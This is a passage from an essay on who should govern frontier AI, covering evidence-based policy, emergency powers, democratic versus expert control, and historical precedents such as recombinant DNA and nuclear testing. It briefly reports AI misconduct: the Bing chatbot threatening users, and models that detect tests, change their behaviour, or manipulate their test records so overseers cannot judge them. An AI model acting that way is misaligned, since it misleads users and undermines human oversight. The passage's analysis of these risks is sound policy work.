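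*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more basic criticism. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this shows AI is like earlier technologies. This seems right, because a technology can spread slowly through offices and still do sudden harm when used by one attacker or during a test.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that governments cannot keep dangerous capabilities from spreading for long. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* she objects that many opponents of restrictions make this point without saying how to deal with the danger. She proposes building defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. This requires someone to notice the capability when it first appears, so her proposal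 supports early testing and reporting even if AI otherwise develops as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### Should rules wait for evidence?

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have banned them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

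Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but he also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had argued for waiting in a letter to him, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

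Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors, including Narayanan, made a more careful case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that the more a policy commits a government, the stronger the evidence for it should be. They wanted more research on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. They still supported some early action, including incident reports, monitoring and a registry.

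*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of proof tends to favour delay because the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure get less attention. A good record can also be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Industries have also used demands for proof to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called such a demand "a formula for inaction and delay".

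Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues' main point depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they go about it, for example by requiring tests and records. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. Without such rules, companies may avoid putting dangers in writing, since lawyers could later use the documents against them in court. Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that governments could adopt without first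 agreeing on which risks are real, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule. The demand for evidence has some force against its ban on releasing certain models, since there was no agreed way to measure the risk, but much less against its audits and 72-hour reports. A similar reporting duty covering the Medicare breach would have cut OpenAI's four-week delay to three days. In 2025, California adopted a narrower law that relies mainly on transparency and incident reports.

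Process rules have limits too. Each one takes some time and money to follow, and a report that a model is dangerous does not by itself stop the model's release. Someone must have the power to act on the report, and lawmakers must decide how much evidence that person needs. The views differ on who bears the burden of proof, what they must prove, and what happens until they prove it.

| View | Who has to prove what | What happens in the meantime |
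|---|---|---|
| Wingspread statement | The developer must show that the activity is safe | The activity does not start |
| Thierer | Critics must show that the danger justifies a restriction, except in extreme cases | Development continues |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The government must justify restrictions even to people who doubt that a catastrophe is likely | Development continues while governments gather evidence and build defences |
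| Bommasani and co-authors | Supporters of a highly committal policy must provide strong evidence | Researchers and governments study and monitor the risks |
| Casper and colleagues | Supporters of a substantive rule may need more evidence, but a lack of evidence does not count against a process rule | Developers test, keep records and report |

The last approach seems the most reasonable place to start for frontier AI. Its burdens are small compared with the harm it might prevent, and it gives critics access to evidence that only developers have now. It does not settle what to do if only a catastrophe could provide convincing evidence of the danger.

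### Could the cure be permanent too?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this last problem to its extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, for example by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, the world would have to stop about 8,000 people.

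If a technology let individuals cause mass destruction, punishing them afterwards would be useless, so the police would have to stop almost every attempt in advance. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors constantly, with officers stepping in whenever it detects something suspicious. He also thinks some technologies that could destroy civilization could be controlled only by effective global governance. He does not recommend building all this now, and warns that such powers could help a despot. But his argument shows how fear of one irreversible disaster could lead to another, in which citizens can never remove the people who are watching them.

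Kapoor and Narayanan worry that emergency controls could gradually become a permanent expansion of government power. They are most suspicious of measures that act on predicted harms, restrict people who have not caused the harm, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. Nuclear controls rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments might have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and then the publication of research. Each new technology could prompt similar demands.

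Governments do sometimes give such powers back. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid many of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. But emergency powers can last for decades. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than forty years later. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto its decision.

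The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger safeguard in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). Emergency powers would expire after a short time unless the legislature renewed them, and each renewal would need a larger majority, rising from half to 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent. A minority could end the emergency by refusing to extend it. South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, a simple majority of the National Assembly can extend it once by up to three months, and further extensions need 60 per cent.

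For frontier AI, governments can also limit how many people the controls affect. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so inspectors could visit their data centres without watching the rest of the population. Governments could also let a public agency stop a model but not use it. The agency would then have less to gain from abusing its power, and courts could review its decisions. These safeguards don't address the power that companies already have, which can also escape democratic control if governments do nothing.

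These safeguards will be harder to maintain as AI gets cheaper. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that kept controlling the same capability would then have to watch far more people. If it let the controls expire, it would have to rely on the defences it had built in the meantime. Legal limits also need courts and officials to enforce them, and a government with much better AI than anyone else might be able to ignore both.

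The danger of permanent emergency rule is therefore a strong objection to controls that are secret, have no end date or cover the whole population, but a much weaker one to public, temporary duties for a few companies. Waiting for a disaster could also make emergency rule more likely. The Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance in the United States, became law about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Legislators who have already agreed on narrow powers, and on how those powers end, would have less reason to write sweeping ones in a panic.

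## Should the public decide, or the experts?

People who agree that AI development should slow down may still disagree about who has the right to slow it. A company could limit its own development, an expert agency could set the limit, or voters could approve one in a referendum.

The oldest argument against leaving such decisions to the public is that ordinary citizens lack the competence to make them, so a qualified few should rule. This is known as the argument for guardianship. The American political scientist Robert Dahl examined it in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), choosing nuclear weapons because they seemed to be the strongest case for guardianship.

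### The argument for guardianship

In his 1985 lecture *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl finds the idea of rule by guardians in Plato, in Confucius and in Lenin's theory of a party that leads because it understands history. Guardians would need to know what is good for the public and how to bring it about. They would also need virtue, by which Dahl means the will to pursue the public good rather than their own.

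Few policies are as complex as nuclear strategy, and none could harm more people. The specialists who manage the weapons have spent years learning things that most voters never will. Dahl recognised this difficulty as early as 1953, when he wrote in an essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016) that it was scarcely debatable that democratic processes were not working effectively for atomic energy. He also argued that guardianship, or rule by experts, should not be dismissed just because brutal regimes have used it as an excuse, since democratic ideas would also look poor if people judged them only by their abuses.

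A similar case exists for AI. Very few people can tell whether a training method has taught a model to get around its controls, and most of them work for AI companies.

### Why expertise is not enough

Dahl replied that nuclear planners have to make moral choices as well as technical ones. They must decide, for example, whether a country may threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war, and whether it should destroy the enemy's cities if its own have already been destroyed. Knowing how missiles work does not help anyone answer these questions, and Dahl saw no reason to think the planners were morally wiser than other people. He suspected their training might even dull their moral sense.

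He asks readers to compare two strategies. One has a good chance of preventing nuclear war, but a war would kill almost every American. The other is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Suppose the first strategy has a 90 per cent chance of preventing war and the second has a 60 per cent chance. The expected loss is then a tenth of the population in both cases. An expert can supply these figures, but the choice depends on whether people care more about avoiding a war or about surviving one. Choosing between a small chance of extinction from AI and a larger chance of a lesser disaster is the same kind of problem.

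Experts also make mistakes within their own field. The United States decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply. Dahl adds that the public may not learn of planners' errors until it is too late.

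These examples show that experts are fallible, but so are voters. Dahl's distinction between delegating authority and giving it away is more useful. A democracy can delegate a great deal of authority to experts and take that authority back if they do badly, whereas people who live under what Dahl calls guardians can recover theirs only by revolution. The scientists at the Food and Drug Administration are not guardians in this sense, because Congress can change the agency's powers.

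When a decision cannot be undone, delegating it to an agency has much the same result as giving up authority over it. If the agency lets a company publish a model's weights, voters cannot recall the weights by abolishing the agency later. The public would therefore have to set the terms in advance, including how much risk the agency may accept.

In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons policy is not sufficiently compatible with democracy under any view of nuclear strategy. If a form of AI had the same problem, the public's most important decision would be whether to have it at all.

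Dahl also defended democracy by arguing that people learn from their mistakes, but nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He argued too that an imperfect democracy is a misfortune while imperfect authoritarian rule is an abomination, so cautious people should choose democracy. But if either kind of government could cause human extinction, the worst outcome is the same under both. The cautious choice is then whichever government is less likely to cause it.

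### A thousand citizens chosen by lot

Dahl accepted that most voters know too little about such questions, and proposed a way to find out what they would think if they knew more. *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (Dahl, 1987) describes a "minipopulus" of about a thousand citizens chosen at random. They would spend a year on one important issue, meeting remotely with a committee of scholars to advise them, and then rank the main options. A separate minipopulus could decide which issues needed attention.

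The group would not make laws. Its ranking would show what the public might prefer if it were equally well informed, and officials who disagreed would have to explain why. Dahl also wanted panels of scholars to prepare information for all citizens. He thought professional associations should appoint the panels so that the government could not. He admitted he worried that he was bringing guardianship back in disguise.

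An earlier passage by Dahl, quoted in Equality by Lot's *Dahl's arguments against an allotted legislature* (2010), helps explain why he gave the group only an advisory role. Officials chosen by lot in ancient Athens answered to an assembly of citizens, but a whole legislature chosen by lot would answer to nobody "except the next lottery". He also feared that a random sample of five hundred might be quite unlike the population.

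The second fear seems exaggerated. If 55 per cent of the public held some view, a truly random group of 500 would have a majority against it only about once in a hundred draws, and a group of 1,000 less than once in a thousand. A more practical worry is that many people would decline to serve, and those who accepted might hold different opinions from those who declined.

The lack of accountability is a better reason for caution. If a group of citizens approved a dangerous model and then disbanded, voters would have nobody to remove from office. If the group only advises, elected officials remain responsible, but they can ignore its advice. The group therefore lacks control in the sense Rosenbacke and colleagues use, which requires the ability to stop something.

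### Do people at risk have a right to decide?

Another argument for public control is based on consent, and it would apply even if experts always judged better than the public. A surgeon who knows exactly which operation a patient needs must still ask the patient's permission.

People can usually refuse a risk for themselves, for example by declining an operation or staying off a plane. But nobody could opt out of a pandemic started with the help of AI, or of a world in which humans had lost control of AI. People can refuse such risks only together, so they have a strong claim to take part in the decision. Dahl quotes John Stuart Mill's related point that people are safe from harm by others only to the extent that they have the power to protect themselves.

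*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that everyone should have a part in governing AI because it will affect everyone. But interest rates also affect everyone, and many democracies let a central bank set them. The argument is more convincing for grave and inescapable risks, because a person harmed by them may lose everything.

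Taken literally, however, requiring everyone's consent would let any one of about eight billion people stop the technology. But a patient hoping for a drug that AI might discover could equally refuse to consent to a delay. The rule would then forbid both building the technology and waiting. Sunstein found the same problem in broad versions of the precautionary principle.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested a more workable standard in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but allows exposure if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For instance, drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from roads. Under this standard, frontier AI developers would have to show that the people who bear the risk also share in the benefits. Someone might still object that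 no share of the benefits could make up for a chance of extinction.

A majority vote is another substitute for unanimous consent, but people who lose a vote have not consented in the ordinary sense. If the decision is irreversible, they cannot try again later, which is a reason to require more than a simple majority. However, such a rule favours whatever happens by default. Suppose 55 per cent of voters want to allow a risky kind of AI. It stays illegal if permission requires two thirds of the vote, but goes ahead if a ban requires two thirds. Most countries are closer to the second case today, since companies may build what no law forbids.

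The argument from consent therefore supports giving people a say in the decision rather than a veto, and it doesn't settle which voting rule to use. It still shows why it is wrong for a company to make such a decision alone, even if the company has judged the risk correctly.

### Those who cannot vote

Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. Even if Congress passed an excellent law on frontier AI after a full public debate, the other 96 per cent would have had no vote on it. The Medicare break-in was a small example of this problem, since Australians had no vote on who regulated OpenAI in the United States.

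Australia can regulate companies that operate there, but it cannot stop a test in California, and a serious enough accident in California would have effects beyond the United States. If a risk crosses borders, the argument from consent supports treaties or shared institutions in addition to national democracy. These have their own democratic problem, because many governments that would sign a treaty do not answer to voters.

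People who are not yet born cannot be consulted. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons discuss several ways to give future generations' interests more weight. Constitutions could protect those generations, and an ombudsman could enforce that protection. Parliaments could reserve seats for young people, or elections could give young voters extra weight. Members of a chamber chosen by lot would not have to worry about elections. Porter and Gibbons doubt that these reforms would be enough, because people who care about the future can still misunderstand it. They also point out that extra votes for the young would break the principle of one person, one vote.

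Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review the work of public bodies and make recommendations but cannot veto their decisions. A stronger office would run into Dahl's objection, since nobody could ask future people whether their representative was doing a good job. Anyone who claimed to speak for trillions of unborn people could also claim to outweigh everyone alive. One way to limit that danger would be to let the representative delay irreversible decisions but not choose a country's goals. Future people will presumably disagree with one another as much as we do, but nearly all of them would want some choices left.

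### Would a just society have to be a democracy?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents or religion. They also would not know which generation they belonged to, so they would have to consider the interests of future people. He argued that they would demand equal basic liberties for everyone, including an equal right to vote and to hold office.

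Porter and Gibbons argue that Rawls's own assumptions give these people a reason not to insist on equal political rights:

1. People who might belong to any generation would want earlier ones to have kept existential risk low, because liberties are useless to anyone who is dead or permanently oppressed.
2. Democracies have weaknesses that make this harder. One vote rarely changes a result, so voters have little reason to study difficult subjects or question beliefs they enjoy holding. Politicians prefer benefits that appear before the next election.
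3. Some other system, perhaps one that nobody has tried, might have fewer of these weaknesses.
4. The people choosing the principles therefore have a reason to let societies experiment with other systems instead of requiring democracy everywhere.

Porter and Gibbons call this political experimentalism. A society might give more power to well-informed citizens, or choose its legislators by lot. It would have to keep Rawls's other liberties, such as freedom of conscience, so the argument does not support dictatorship. Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know that any alternative is better than democracy, and they leave open whether other considerations, including the self-respect people gain from political equality, outweigh the reason to experiment.

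The conclusion is modest because the third step requires so little. Nobody knows that free speech always minimises existential risk either, and Porter and Gibbons accept that people might have reason to give up other liberties too, if those turned out to hinder efforts to reduce that risk. Many readers will take this as a sign that the mere possibility of doing better is too weak a reason to give up a basic right.

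The experiments would also be hard to learn from. Porter and Gibbons recognise that nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system handles it best, so they would compare how well systems make informed, rational and long-term decisions in general. That comparison might take decades. Citizens who had lost the vote could not use it to end the experiment, so a society could get locked into a political system it had adopted to reduce the risk of another kind of lock-in.

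The argument only partly fits frontier AI. AI is complicated, so voters' ignorance is a serious problem. But Porter and Gibbons are also concerned with dangers that are unlikely or very distant, such as exploding stars. If dangerous AI might arrive within a few years, today's politicians could still be in office then, which would give them more reason to care. Porter and Gibbons treat the risk from misaligned AI as disputed and rely on clearer cases, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

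### Can a group judge well without feedback?

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, disputes the claim that uninformed voters make bad decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large and varied group can judge better than a few experts, even if each expert knows more than anyone in the group.

Part of the case for letting the public decide rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 55 per cent chance of getting it right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each person has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. And if everyone copies the same newspaper, the majority will be right only as often as the newspaper is.

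Landemore puts more weight on diversity. People who think in different ways make different mistakes and notice different things. One of her examples is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which jurors ready to convict a young man of murder gradually find faults in the evidence. One juror notices marks on a witness's nose and realises she normally wears glasses.

Porter and Gibbons reply that a large group does better only if its members are competent enough, and that voters often are not. They add that political parties and the media frequently mislead the voters who rely on them for guidance. Some of these objections would apply less to Dahl's minipopulus, whose members would have a year to study the question.

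The jurors in the film never learn who committed the murder, but they still improve their verdict because they can recognise a bad argument when someone points it out. A group discussing AI could do the same, for example by noticing that a company had chosen its own tests or made contradictory claims.

Still, there is a limit to how much arguments can help a group. The best-known mathematical model of diversity, published by Lu Hong and Scott Page in 2004, assumes that everyone can recognise a better solution when somebody finds one. People may be unable to do that for a question such as whether a superintelligence would accept correction. Condorcet's theorem doesn't help either, because nobody can find out whether each voter has a 55 or a 45 per cent chance of being right, so a larger group might only be more confident in its mistake.

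Chess players and weather forecasters develop good judgement because they soon see whether they were right. Neither experts nor the public have had that kind of practice at judging the risk of human extinction, and without it experts can mistake their shared assumptions for knowledge.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that this has happened in the study of existential risk. They describe a small field, based mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and heavily funded by very rich donors. Its most influential approach aims for a future of advanced technology and enormous numbers of happy people, some of whom might no longer be human. Under one early definition from this approach, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Most people would probably be surprised to see that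 future put in the same category as nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will do more harm than good. One of their examples is Bostrom's idea of universal surveillance. Another comes from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years. They say the book recommends research on building advanced AI safely, rather than a moratorium or democratic control. People who do not want the technology might think this recommendation adds to the danger.

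Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual opinion can be correct. Their evidence that the field is narrow is a reason to check its advice, but it does not show that the advice is harmful. Ordinary citizens could also choose a harmful response, particularly when they are frightened. Cremer and Kemp think most people would probably agree that humanity should avoid extinction, but people disagree about which other futures to prevent and what to give up to prevent them.

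Experts and the public could divide the work. Experts are most useful on questions where they get regular feedback, such as whether a model can break into a particular kind of computer system. They should publish their predictions so that others can see how often they are right. The public has the better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable and what would justify it. Neither group can reliably estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but a citizens' group can at least insist that its advisers come from rival schools of thought, so that it hears the disagreement.

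### When the overseers understand less than the system

Dahl assumed that competent guardians might exist and asked whether they should rule. With AI, eventually nobody may understand the system well enough to judge it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost argued that oversight depends on people being able to evaluate what they oversee. He then looked for signs of strain in existing institutions.

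Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements, ordered roughly by how far the AI system's abilities exceed those of its overseers. He asked the same six questions about each one, using laws, official reports and earlier research as evidence. The questions concern:

- whether the arrangement gives reasons that the public could accept (legitimacy)
- whether someone must answer for failures (accountability)
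- whether outsiders can correct or stop the system (corrigibility)
- whether the people affected can challenge decisions (non-domination)
- whether the right level of government is in charge (subsidiarity)
- whether the arrangement can survive a failure of one of its parts (resilience)

This produced 36 ratings, each "strong", "adequate", "strained" or "failing". The table counts the two lower ratings.

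| Arrangement | Strained or failing, out of six | Failing on |
|---|---|---|
| Software that advises American judges on sentencing | 3 | None |
| American regulation of medical devices that use AI | 1 | None |
| The EU AI Act | 3 | None |
| International nuclear inspections, included as a possible model for AI | 2 | None |
| The UK AI Security Institute | 4 | Corrigibility |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience |

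Rost distinguishes secrecy from deeper kinds of opacity. A court could understand the sentencing software if its maker had to disclose how it works. Disclosure is less useful when a model detects a test and changes its behaviour, or when a company writes the rules, runs the tests and interprets the results itself.

He also suggests that greater capability strains legitimacy and non-domination more than it strains corrigibility and resilience. People have to understand a decision before they can judge the reasons for it or challenge it. But a regulator with the legal power can order a shutdown without knowing how a system works inside.

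The ratings only weakly support this idea. Legitimacy is strained or failing in four of the six cases and corrigibility in three, so changing one rating could close the gap. Non-domination is strained or failing in five, but one of these is the sentencing software, which predicts who will reoffend no better than untrained people do, so superior ability cannot explain the strain there.

Rost acknowledges the main limits. He developed the questions and gave all the ratings himself, and he discloses that he runs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI. The most capable systems in the sample also have some of the weakest institutions, so it is impossible to tell which causes the strain. For example, companies' voluntary commitments might score just as badly if the AI were simple. Without those commitments, the counts for the four remaining AI arrangements are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which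 shows no clear trend. Rost presents his findings as hypotheses for others to test.

The comparison with medical devices is encouraging, because a regulator with legal powers and long experience can oversee fairly sophisticated technology. But these devices are mostly narrow systems whose performance the regulator's staff can still check. If staff could no longer check a frontier model's performance, they might turn to another AI system for advice. People usually decide which expert to trust by looking at past record, conflicts of interest and what rival experts think. Rost argues that these checks fail for the most capable AI, because it has no true peers and much of its record comes from tests it may be able to manipulate. The regulator could still order a shutdown, but it could not trust its own judgement or its adviser's about when to do so.

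## How did the public control earlier technologies with irreversible risks?

Voters and officials have often had to decide how to handle technologies they did not fully understand. Recombinant DNA, nuclear weapons and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous all carried a risk of irreversible harm. In each case, it helps to know who raised the alarm, who decided, what the public controlled, what people learned, and whether anyone later revised the restriction.

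### Recombinant DNA: the scientists' pause

The scientists splicing genes between organisms were the first to worry about it. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on inserting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody could enforce this pause, but as far as anyone knows, researchers kept to it.

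In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. Most were biologists, though a few lawyers took part and journalists attended. They agreed that researchers could do most experiments if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do at all. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach, with four levels of laboratory security, from P1 to P4.

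The public had no vote in any of this. The scientists showed restraint, but they were also judging the safety of experiments they wanted to do.

### The Cambridge review board

Harvard planned to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council held hearings before overflowing audiences on 23 June and 7 July 1976. It then voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

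The council also asked the city manager to appoint a review board of residents. He chose nine people, according to the Harvard Crimson, or seven, according to a later account in Cambridge Day. The members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. None had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would.

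In December, the board unanimously recommended that research in P3 laboratories go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. It also insisted that scientists should not settle such questions among themselves. In February 1977, Cambridge City Council turned the recommendations into a city ordinance. Every institution doing the research had to train its laboratory staff and write a manual of its procedures, which a new city biohazards committee would review. The ordinance prohibited P4 work in the city. The Harvard Crimson reported that the vote was unanimous and that even Vellucci supported the ordinance.

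The way the board worked is better evidence of its judgement than the fact that the research has not caused the epidemics people feared. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and his colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists in favour had the more polished argument. The existing data also supported them, but in another case a lay panel could be misled by better speakers whose evidence was weaker.

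The board only advised, but the council could stop the research and had done so before the board first met. Harvard and its scientists therefore had a strong reason to answer the board's questions.

### How the rules on recombinant DNA were relaxed

In the late 1970s, American government researchers tested the danger by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and feeding the bacteria to mice in a maximum-containment laboratory. The mice did not become infected. Critics objected that one virus was too narrow a test, but other studies also suggested that the standard laboratory bacteria were unlikely to start an epidemic.

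NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed only basic precautions. By 1988, Morone and Woodhouse wrote, researchers had done thousands of experiments without any known harm to health. They thought the burden of proof had moved to those who still considered the research unreasonably risky. Some observers still worried about releasing modified organisms outdoors and growing them in industrial vats.

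Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. The NIH guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so they did not bind companies that used only their own money, but the Cambridge ordinance applied to everyone in the city. When companies became interested in making products with recombinant DNA, the council revived the review board in 1980 to study commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Cambridge has since become one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away.

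The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) also includes a 1993 amendment that helps keep it up to date. Changes to the definitions in the federal guidelines take effect locally after 60 days unless the health commissioner acts on them first. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing those guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards but removes paperwork for low-risk research.

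### Nuclear weapons: secrecy and the Joint Committee

The public had much less control over nuclear weapons. The United States spent about $2 billion building the first atomic bombs, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Harry Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb nearly two weeks after he became president in April 1945. That July, the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned him not to use it on Japan without first publishing detailed surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. Truman probably never saw the petition. Unlike Berg, the petitioners could not publish their letter, because the project was secret.

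In 1946, Congress passed a law moving the US nuclear weapons programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The law also automatically made information about designing and producing the weapons secret, so citizens who wanted to debate nuclear policy often could not find out the facts.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. It was one of the most powerful committees Congress has ever had. It handled atomic energy bills for both chambers and later gained the power to authorise the Atomic Energy Commission's spending. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". But the committee's members could not share secrets with voters or most of their colleagues, and many wanted a larger nuclear programme.

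In the debate over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, legislators with access to the secrets pushed for the weapon harder than the government's scientific advisers did. In October 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to develop it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, pressed President Truman to go ahead. Perhaps a hundred people took part in the debate or knew its details, although one senator let part of the secret slip on television. Truman announced his decision to go ahead in January 1950, and Congress never held a separate vote on it.

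Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977, after critics had long complained that it promoted nuclear energy as well as overseeing it. Morone and Woodhouse report that many people came to believe that too little outside scrutiny had left the Atomic Energy Commission's policy on civilian reactors badly flawed.

Decisions about using the weapons were even further from voters' control. An American president can order a nuclear attack without asking Congress. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower secretly authorized some military commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. The government released the documents only decades later. Dahl worried about this kind of delegation, since voters could not take back authority they did not know the president had given.

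### Public pressure and the 1963 test ban

The public had more influence over nuclear tests, because people outside government could see and measure some of the damage. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that year. Tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

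In St Louis, Missouri, scientists and volunteers collected baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them, a radioactive substance that fallout from nuclear weapons tests had carried into milk. Parents could understand the results without access to secret documents. In November 1961, tens of thousands of American women demonstrated against the tests.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. In August 1963, the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Protest had made testing politically damaging, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened the leaders, so it is hard to say how much the public achieved on its own.

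The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. Governments could still test underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China did not sign, and they continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Negotiators left out underground tests partly because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. Tests in the atmosphere were easier to ban because other countries could detect them from far away. In 1996 governments agreed on a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

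### Making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities. Supporters hoped it would help them recognise dangerous viruses in nature, but critics feared that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

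For about a year starting in 2012, flu researchers voluntarily paused experiments that might make the virus more dangerous or easier to catch. In 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for such experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a government panel began reviewing the riskiest proposals case by case. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It also says that NIH kept funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan, China, during the pause, and that the panel never examined those experiments. NIH officials have denied that this work met the definition of the research they were supposed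 to stop. The panel relied on the funding agencies to send it proposals, so it couldn't control experiments they didn't send.

The government introduced a broader policy in 2024 and then quickly rescinded it, according to Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025). In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that the pause would last until the government had a safer and more enforceable policy. Officials had 120 days to act, according to the same article, but they took more than 14 months.

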